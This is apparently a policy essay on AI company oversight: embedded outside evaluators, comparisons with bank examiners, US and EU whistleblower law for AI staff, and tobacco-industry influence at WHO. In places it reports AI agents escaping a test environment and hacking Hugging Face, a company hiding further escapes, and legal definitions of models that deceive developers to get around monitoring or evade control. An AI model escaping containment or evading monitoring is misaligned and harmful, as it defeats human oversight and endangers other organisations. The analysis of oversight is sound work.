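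On 12 September, Altman had promised employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall well short of it. The evaluators have no access to Slack, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR's first assignment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, which is narrower than the survey it had proposed. Transluce gets six weeks and can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, including METR's main contact for the incident inquiry, saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

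OpenAI describes this as a first phase and says longer engagements will follow. It says it developed the rules with the evaluators' help to balance access against security. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI's effort but was glad to have it, since nobody had forced the company to do anything.

### How far an invited evaluator can be independent

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with this privileged access know, explicitly or implicitly, "that it comes at a cost". METR confirms in its footnote that she is right about the pressure, but how far METR gives in to it is a separate question.

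The best evidence that METR doesn't always give in is its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion, and faulted the analysis, including a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much about overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access, which suggests it wanted more than praise. This is only one case, though, and METR was judging the quality of an argument. No embedded evaluator has yet told the public that a company's most profitable model is too dangerous to release, so we don't know what would happen if one did.

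METR's finances also help it stay independent. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to a list of updates from METR, so it could lose access to a company and still pay its staff, though it would have much less to study. An evaluator that takes no fee but needs unreleased models for all its best work still depends on companies for access. That is better than depending on them for money, since losing access at one company doesn't put anyone out of a job. The free credits are a lesser concern because investigators can't spend them on much besides the investigation.

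Size is a separate difficulty. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the useful test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same agreement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. (Both men work for companies that sell security services, and more outside testing would presumably be good for business.)

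Krell is surely right that six people can't examine everything, but the monitoring pilot suggests they don't have to, since two researchers found serious holes in three weeks by choosing one system and attacking it. A small team can be effective if it picks its own targets and the company can't predict them, just as auditing a few tax returns makes everyone more careful. This approach is much less effective if the evaluators have to agree their questions with the company beforehand, as METR did for the incident inquiry. A clean report from a small team is also weak evidence about anything the team didn't examine.

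People also move between the evaluators and the companies. Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for example, joined OpenAI. An employee of an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI may not want to embarrass it. A company may also want to buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

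The usual defence of movement between labs and evaluators is that few people understand these systems, and most of them learned by working on them. Banning all movement would leave evaluators with less skilled staff. Balesni and Wang also kept arguing for outside scrutiny after they joined OpenAI, which is some evidence that people can bring an evaluator's habits into a company, as well as a company's habits to an evaluator. A waiting period of perhaps a year before evaluators may join a company they have assessed would remove the most obvious temptation with modest drawbacks. The companies' idea of barring evaluators from working at two labs at once is meant to protect secrets instead, but it would also stop any one evaluator from noticing that one lab does badly what another does well.

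### The record of resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident examiners, the government officials who have worked inside the largest banks for decades to find risks before they reach the public. The examiners' experience has not been entirely encouraging.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. In a confidential 2009 review, he found that examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors, who tended to press for a consensus that weakened the findings. Some staff told him that examiners were captured soon after they arrived at a bank. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

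Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011, was one of the new examiners. She worked at Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra says her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed says it fired her for her performance, and it rejected her criticism of its supervision. Goldman said it did have a policy. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In extracts that journalists broadcast in 2014, Fed officials sounded more critical of one Goldman deal among themselves than they did in front of the bank. A judge dismissed her lawsuit that year on a legal point, without deciding why she was fired.

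By Segarra's account, the pressure came from her own office, and Goldman didn't need to do anything. METR could put similar pressure on its own staff. Its six people at Anthropic may be blunt, but METR edits their work and also has to maintain relations with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Banks offer some evidence on rotation as well. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the two in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks nearly twice as often. More banks failed in states where the state supervisors were more lenient relative to the federal ones. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the leniency, and pointed instead to differences in resources and in how much weight supervisors gave to the local economy. Because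 it compared agencies, it can't settle whether moving individual examiners every few years keeps them honest. But it does show that a lenient supervisor can be detected by having someone else examine the same thing. OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different subject, so their verdicts can't be compared.

The most serious difference between outside evaluators and bank examiners is legal power. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and must show them its records. If they find something wrong, their agency can order changes, impose fines and in some cases remove executives. METR has only what Anthropic agreed to give it, and the White House accord created no agency that could intervene if a company changed its mind.

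American law keeps most bank examination findings confidential, so a supervisor can be too gentle for years before anyone outside notices. METR can publish its findings, but its influence depends on customers, investors and lawmakers who read them and are willing to act. A bank supervisor who found a risk analysis as weak as the one METR criticised in May could have ordered the bank to redo it. METR published its objections, and in November it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next report.

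## Whistleblower law for AI company staff

METR can still pay its staff if an AI company stops cooperating with it. But a safety researcher employed by the company who falls out with it can lose salary, unvested shares and access all at once, and then has only legal protection. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain matters to certain people. In the United States, most of these laws don't cover AI safety staff's main concerns.

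### Dangers that break no law

Congress has tended to write whistleblower laws for one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* mentions a 1978 law that covers nuclear energy workers. Sayidali and colleagues add that the Enron scandal led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis to the Dodd-Frank Act. AI employees have to rely on whichever of these laws happens to fit their case. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff of a publicly traded company with AI products if they report securities fraud or a breach of the financial regulator's rules. A Google researcher could therefore have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley if they think the company misled investors about a model, but not if they think the model is dangerous and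 Google has told investors so.

California, where most of the leading developers are based, has a general whistleblower law for employees in every industry. But it protects only reports that an employer has broken a law, and building a dangerous AI system is mostly legal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who, before July 2026, noticed that the company's agents could escape their test environment and told a government body. They think it unclear whether any law would have protected that person. The agents' later hack of Hugging Face was presumably illegal, but by then a warning would have been of little use, and running tests in an insecure environment may not have been illegal.

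Federal civil servants have for decades had a better rule, which lets them report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. In her case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

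An engineer's warning that "agents in this test can reach the internet through that server, and the next run starts on Monday" would do well on all three. Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade would probably fail, because it concerns an enormous harm but no particular event. The standard therefore favours specific warnings. Hubinger and the others who spoke publicly in 2026 mostly avoided these because they are much more likely to breach a confidentiality agreement.

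### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for training. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was known to be large.

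SB 53's new protection applies to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide which. Jacob Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, would probably not have qualified as a covered employee.

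A covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, without pointing to a broken law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, which is a fairly generous test, but "catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

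- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths does not meet the definition, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. A cyberattack of any size is also excluded if a person directed it. Employees have to estimate how many people could die before they know whether it is safe to speak, and nobody can say with much confidence whether a leaky test environment puts 5 people at risk or 500.

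SB 53 offers an easier route, open to every employee. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Violating any of these duties is illegal, so California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report it. If a company promises sealed test environments in its framework and an engineer knows that they leak, she can report the broken promise without addressing how many people could die. LawAI calls this the first time that employees have had protection for correcting what companies say about their frameworks, although it covers only reports to the authorities.

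The weakness of this route is that companies write the frameworks. For example, OpenAI states that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so an employee has no breach to report if the review never takes place.

### How a report works under SB 53

Covered employees who learn of a danger can report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI notes that the term "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress. The attorney general may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor or other agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the report through a records request.

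Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. The chief executive therefore can't legally keep these reports from the board. But a company can make major release decisions within a quarter. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1.

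The anonymity is also easy to lose. If six people knew about the hole in the test environment, the company can guess who reported it, and LawAI finds nothing in the act that explicitly forbids the company from trying. LawAI also notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore use the channel as intended and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

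An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can temporarily block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. The company may have to pay the employee's legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in about ten and a half minutes, so the main deterrent is the employee's lawsuit.

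### The complaint about late amendments

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the California act narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Earlier drafts covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on AI risks. The final act leaves them out, although LawAI says developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented and says the act lacks proper remedies.

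The complaint about remedies seems overstated, given the burden of proof and the court orders. The narrow definition also has a reasonable defence, which comes partly from LawAI. People who handle these risks every day are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed, and other employees can still report violations. This is a decent defence of how the law treats employees, but it doesn't justify SB 53's lack of protection for a contractor who finds the hole in the test environment, or for the staff of an outside evaluator such as METR.

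### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have never read the civil service version of this standard as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

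*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, two groups that study whistleblowing in the AI industry, recommends removing the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill because the bill doesn't define them. The current wording might require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. Read literally, the bill might not protect the first person to tell a manager about a danger, since the company has not yet had a chance to respond. A court would probably avoid such a perverse reading, but an employee can't count on that.

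Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act. The bill doesn't mention outside safety groups or journalists. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the department took more than 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. An engineer on $400,000 a year who won after two years would be owed $1.6 million in back pay. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares she would have earned in that time, which at an AI company could be worth more than her salary.

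Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill would give employees six years to bring a claim. In practice they may have less time, because they must complain to the Labor Department before going to court, and the bill applies to those complaints the procedure of an airline whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. The bill also offers no reward like those the SEC pays people who report securities fraud.

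No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first. *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. OpenAI's old exit terms are the obvious example of such agreements.

LawAI has written that the bill meets almost all of LawAI's criteria for a good AI whistleblower law. AIWI also supports the bill but wants it to protect a wider range of people. Most of the published analysis comes from supporters like these, and much less has been published arguing against the bill.

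Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support to the chairman of the committee that must consider it first. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 230 amendments from the same day, all ordered "to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate had not yet taken them up. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

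*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If the whistleblower protections don't pass with that bill or on their own before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will no longer chair a committee, but half of the whistleblower bill's original sponsors were Democrats, so its chances may be no worse.

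The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, includes a section against retaliation, but the package could also weaken the protections staff have now. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress replaced SB 53's duties with looser ones, employees might no longer be able to report a company's breach of its safety framework as a violation. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the package's two authors, has since been reworking its main safety bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

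### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section, but staff there already have more protection than most Americans. The state's general whistleblower law covers both employees and contractors, and it protects reports of violations of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. LawAI notes that serious harm to even one person can be enough to meet the danger standard. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois added a similar danger standard to its general whistleblower law in 2025. Both states' frontier AI laws take effect at the start of 2027, and staff will then be able to report breaches of them as violations of law.

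The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Covering relatives would be useful in San Francisco, where LawAI notes that both members of a couple often work in AI. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer then harms the person who reported, a court must presume retaliation until the employer proves otherwise.

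Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. It lets insiders send an encrypted, anonymous report in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law or of conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so it doesn't protect every warning of danger. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the directive protects someone who reports an unsafe test of an unreleased model. Most of the people who run such tests at the leading developers work in California or London. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but she would struggle to enforce a European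 right against an American employer.

### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer responsible for test environments believes that AI agents could escape from one and attack other companies' systems. She doesn't know of any law her employer has broken. The table shows when each law would protect her if she worked where it applies.

| Law | She tells a manager | She tells a regulator | She tells an outside safety group | She tells a journalist |
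|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law today | Only if an industry law happens to fit | Only if an industry law happens to fit | No | No |
| California's general law | Only if she reasonably believes the company broke a law | On the same condition | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic or the company broke the act | On the same condition, to the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
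| General laws of New York and Illinois | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, though in New York she must usually try to tell the employer first | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Probably, though the company may need to have mishandled the danger first | On the same condition, and Congress counts too | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she reasonably believes it involves a breach of EU law | On the same condition | Not for a private conversation | Sometimes: if the authorities failed to act in time, or the danger is imminent or irreversible |

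None of these laws protects a private conversation with an outside safety group, which is what OpenAI seems to have objected to when it dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Under the European rules, the engineer may be safer in an emergency publishing her warning in a newspaper than discussing it privately with an expert who could tell her whether she is wrong. A company can fix this, because the directive lets it appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel.

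### Company policies and use of the channels

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In mid-2025 it was still the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Publication helps employees because they can show the policy to a lawyer without asking the company for a copy, which might attract attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter calls on them to remind staff of the whistleblowing policy every year and not to retaliate against workers who warn the authorities about the most serious risks.

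Evidence about whether people use these channels is scarce. SB 53 requires companies to share internal reports with their directors but not with the public. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about reports from covered employees. Even a precise count will be hard to interpret. Three reports in a year could mean that little went wrong, that staff were afraid, or that few knew they qualified. A rise to thirty might be good news if it meant staff had begun to trust the system.

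Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, but their warning had little effect. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished them. A law against retaliation could not have helped them further, because they had already spoken safely and the executives had overruled them.

### Trade secrets and security

An employer's best argument for secrecy is that an exact warning often contains information a thief would want. An engineer explaining how AI agents could escape from a test environment may have to describe the company's network, and a newspaper article about the flaw could help an attacker until someone fixes it. The engineer could also be wrong, and the company can't take back a trade secret once she has published it.

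American law lets whistleblowers disclose trade secrets but limits who can receive them. Since 2016 a federal statute has let people give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 takes much the same approach to reports of some dangers. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it allows, and keeps those reports out of public records. This seems a fair compromise, since an official can study confidential material, such as a network diagram, without publishing it.

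But the compromise works only if the official can act on the diagram, which LawAI doubts. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An engineer could therefore follow SB 53 fully and still reach an official who can only write back to the company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that was after the harm, and the state alleged that the company had broken the law.

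The case for secrecy is much weaker when an employee reveals only that agents have escaped. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other escape by its agents for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Yet an employee who revealed only that the escape had happened might have had no protection. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires physical harm or a link to catastrophic risk, so the company may not have had to report the escape.

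The EU's rule on disclosures to journalists would be a sensible addition to American law. It gives the authorities a fixed time to act and lets the employee go public if they don't, or at once if the danger is imminent. Employers would still have a strong reason to cooperate with regulators, and staff would have recourse if a regulator ignored them. The rule could require employees to reveal only what the warning needs, as the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter offered to do. Some employees would misjudge whether a danger was imminent, and a few secrets would get out. That seems acceptable when the alternative is a confidential report to an office that can't act on it.

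### What a law can't fix

Even a well-written law depends on proof of why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove that OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still there. SB 53's burden of proof helps in such cases, because a dismissal soon after a report may be enough to make the company explain itself. But SB 53 explicitly allows discipline for unrelated conduct, so the company can answer by citing a genuine breach of its rules. Most people who have worked somewhere for three years have forwarded a document they shouldn't have.

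A lawsuit can test that answer much better than public argument can, because a court can order the company to hand over records of how it treated others who broke the same rule. If the company settles, though, the records will probably stay private, and other employees will learn little about what is safe to say.

Lawsuits are also slow. Teresa Chambers won her job back in 2011, more than seven years after she spoke to The Washington Post. An AI researcher who returned after even two years would find the models she warned about several generations out of date. A court can make the company rehire her, but it can't make her team trust her or invite her to meetings where people raise concerns. A foreign researcher on a common type of American work visa may have only 60 days after losing the job to find another employer or leave the country.

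A whistleblower who needed a new employer would be looking in a very small industry. The federal bill would forbid a company from blacklisting its former staff, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so a rival that quietly decided not to hire a known whistleblower would probably not violate it.

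## The World Health Organization and the tobacco industry

National whistleblower laws seldom help the staff of international organisations, because national courts generally can't hear cases against these bodies. Officials at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, take employment disputes to an international tribunal instead. But WHO's worst trouble with the tobacco industry came mainly from outside influence rather than dismissals. Between the late 1970s and the 1990s, cigarette companies secretly paid some of its advisers, lobbied its member states and tried to turn other UN agencies against it. WHO's staff nevertheless helped persuade governments to adopt a tobacco treaty in 2003, the first public health treaty the agency had initiated.

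### The committee and its evidence

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, became WHO's director-general in 1998. The next year she appointed four outside experts to find out whether tobacco companies had tried to undermine the agency. Thomas Zeltner, who ran Switzerland's public health office, led the group. The other members were David Kessler, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, Anke Martiny of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, and Fazel Randera, South Africa's inspector general of intelligence. WHO published their findings as *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000).

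Lawsuits in the United States had forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. The committee's eight researchers spent the first half of 2000 searching websites and two archives, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, and found more than 700 relevant documents. With Brundtland's permission, they also interviewed about a dozen people, mainly to understand particular documents.

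This evidence has limits. Lawyers collected the papers to prove what the companies did in the United States, and most date from before 1995. British American Tobacco (BAT) ran the Guildford archive itself, took about 11 weeks to supply copies and withheld two documents that it had already given to others. The committee also took the papers largely at face value, although an employee writing to a manager may claim credit for something that would have happened anyway.

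The committee was not neutral. Zeltner sat on WHO's executive board, and WHO was about to negotiate a treaty that the industry opposed. But the committee printed the denials of the people it accused, often beside the documents that contradicted them, so readers can judge for themselves. Philip Morris and BAT rejected the accusations and said WHO had misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*. Zeltner told BBC News that the committee had not really analysed whether the companies broke any law (*Big tobacco accused of dirty tricks*, 2000).

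### Advisers, growers and friendly scientists

In November 1988 senior Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan against 26 threats to their business, the first of which was WHO's tobacco programme. The company planned to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" the programme, partly through organisations that looked independent.

One of the industry's methods was to have an ally inside a health organization. Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, wrote newspaper articles arguing that WHO should spend its money on infectious diseases rather than tobacco. In 1990 he joined a committee at the Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. The World Health Organization committee found that he had billed British American Tobacco (BAT) a monthly consulting fee during at least part of his time there. A BAT employee wrote in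 1991 that Dietrich had persuaded the office to drop tobacco from its priorities for that year. An official at the office insisted that Dietrich had no influence over tobacco policy, and Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him. His bills are hard to reconcile with that denial, but they don't show that he influenced the office's priorities.

Philip Morris also hoped to benefit from a senior WHO official who, while still in the job, discussed joining a law firm that would advise the company on dealing with WHO. The official did not join the firm.

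The companies found it easier to work through another UN body, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). It helped poor countries grow profitable crops, including tobacco, so it had its own legitimate reason to disagree with WHO. An industry group called it a "natural ally". The companies funded and directed the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which claimed to represent farmers and lobbied national delegates to both agencies. The delegates often didn't know who was paying for it. In 1989 the FAO published reports on tobacco's economic importance over WHO's vigorous objection. Industry staff credited their own lobbying, though they may have exaggerated its effect. Some countries did depend on tobacco exports, as the committee acknowledged, and a delegate from Malawi could defend the crop's importance without being paid to.

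The industry's most expensive campaign concerned passive smoking. In 1988 WHO's cancer research agency began a large study of lung cancer in people who had never smoked. In 1993 Philip Morris set out to delay the study, influence its wording and limit its effect on policy. Scientists working for the industry contacted the investigators, often without revealing who had sent them, and obtained confidential information about early results. The committee found no sign that the industry's scientists changed the study's results.

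The tobacco industry had much more success with journalists, getting newspapers around the world to report that the study had found no risk. The study, published in 1998, estimated that people married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. The margin of error ran from a 7% lower risk to a 44% higher one, so the study was too small to settle the matter by itself.

The companies also used scientific institutes that had other sponsors and their own reputations. *WHO says tobacco industry "used" institute to undermine its policies*, a March 2001 BMJ article, describes WHO's later allegation that tobacco money helped finance a symposium on smoking run by the International Life Sciences Institute, a body funded partly by food and drinks companies.

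### One consultant and one pesticide

The committee's best-documented case concerns EBDCs, fungicides that protect tobacco and many food crops from mould and break down into a chemical called ETU. In a US government study, 4 of 50 unexposed female mice developed liver tumours, compared with 44 of 50 given a moderate dose of ETU and 48 of 50 given the highest. In December 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called ETU a probable human carcinogen. Manufacturers had already stopped selling EBDCs for use on American tobacco.

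CORESTA, a research organisation run by the tobacco companies, feared that growers elsewhere would lose the fungicides too. The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a panel run by WHO and the FAO, sets safe intake levels. If the panel found no safe level for ETU, manufacturers might stop making EBDCs altogether.

In 1990 CORESTA hired Gaston Vettorazzi, a toxicologist who had run the WHO side of that panel until he retired in 1988. He agreed to review the evidence on EBDCs for $70,000. CORESTA's board at first only let him gather information, because it worried that a review might give the industry's enemies something to use against it.

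The scientific argument depended on whether ETU damages genes. Regulators usually assume that no dose of a gene-damaging chemical is completely safe, but one that causes tumours only by disturbing hormones may be harmless below a certain dose. The EPA had concluded that ETU damages genes and that it could identify no safe threshold. Vettorazzi concluded the opposite on both points. He attributed the liver tumours to hormones as well, without citing direct evidence. Tobacco company scientists edited his reviews, and one from Philip Morris told him it was too strong to say that ETU was not a carcinogen.

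In January 1992 CORESTA's board let Vettorazzi send the reviews to the panel on condition that he mentioned neither CORESTA nor tobacco. John Herrman, his successor at WHO, was short of money and looking for help wherever he could get it, and had already welcomed Vettorazzi's offer of free assistance. CORESTA then paid Vettorazzi about $100,000 for work from June 1992 to the end of 1993, which included assisting WHO. Herrman never asked who was paying Vettorazzi and assumed the funders included pesticide manufacturers.

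Vettorazzi attended the panel's meeting in September 1993 as a temporary adviser. He could speak but not vote, and copies of his reviews were in the room. The panel decided that ETU does not damage genes and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.004 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. CORESTA's board called the outcome "a very positive result for the industry". Limits based on this intake later became part of international trade rules, so a country that banned EBDCs might have to defend the ban.

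The World Health Organization committee could not establish whether Vettorazzi influenced the panel's evaluation. The panel kept no minutes, and WHO had thrown away the working papers. Herrman said that Vettorazzi was one of 15 to 20 scientists at the meeting and did not take part in making the decisions. Penelope Fenner-Crisp of the EPA, who wrote up the discussion, remembered no particular contribution from him. She thought the evaluation was reasonable by the panel's own methods, which had always given less weight to liver tumours in mice. However, the panel's published assessment left out some of the same awkward evidence that Vettorazzi had left out. The committee recommended that independent experts look at the pesticides again.

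Vettorazzi told the committee that he had formed his opinion of ETU before CORESTA hired him, and the papers contain no sign that he changed it for money. CORESTA found an expert whose sincere view already suited it and paid for him to attend. Intent is usually the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture to prove. Here the documents show it in detail, but nobody can show an effect on policy.

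### How the secretariat used its powers

In *Rules for the World*, Barnett and Finnemore argue that officials of international organisations gain real autonomy from their authority as experts and administrators, whereas many scholars of international politics have treated bodies like WHO as instruments of their member states. Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner reached a similar conclusion about environmental bodies in their 2009 book *Managers of Global Change*. They distinguished cognitive influence (changing what governments know), normative influence (shaping negotiations and rules) and executive influence (helping countries carry out the rules). WHO's staff used all three in the campaign for a tobacco treaty.

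WHO's constitution had allowed its member states to adopt health treaties since 1948, but they had never adopted one. They asked for a tobacco treaty in 1996, and little happened until Brundtland became director-general. She made tobacco and malaria her two leading projects and created a new office for tobacco, the Tobacco Free Initiative. In May 1999 the member states agreed to start negotiating. A director-general can't make governments want a treaty, but she can assign her best staff to work on one and raise it whenever she meets a minister.

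Her staff also worked on the evidence. The companies' best argument in poor countries had been economic, so a medical answer was of limited use. In 1999 the World Bank published a study, prepared with WHO, which found that higher tobacco taxes would reduce smoking and raise revenue, and that most countries would not lose jobs overall. Finance ministers were more likely to believe this from the World Bank than from doctors. The Zeltner report came out on 2 August 2000, about two months before the first round of negotiations. Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* described it as likely to help persuade countries to sign. The report also gave delegates who had heard from tobacco growers grounds to ask who was paying those growers.

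WHO's secretariat also gained influence through drafting. Before the formal talks, a working group of governments met twice, and the secretariat turned the group's discussions into a provisional text with alternative wordings for many clauses. A country with one health attaché in Geneva could not have produced such a document and was likely to work from whatever it received. Governments still rewrote the text heavily over six rounds of talks.

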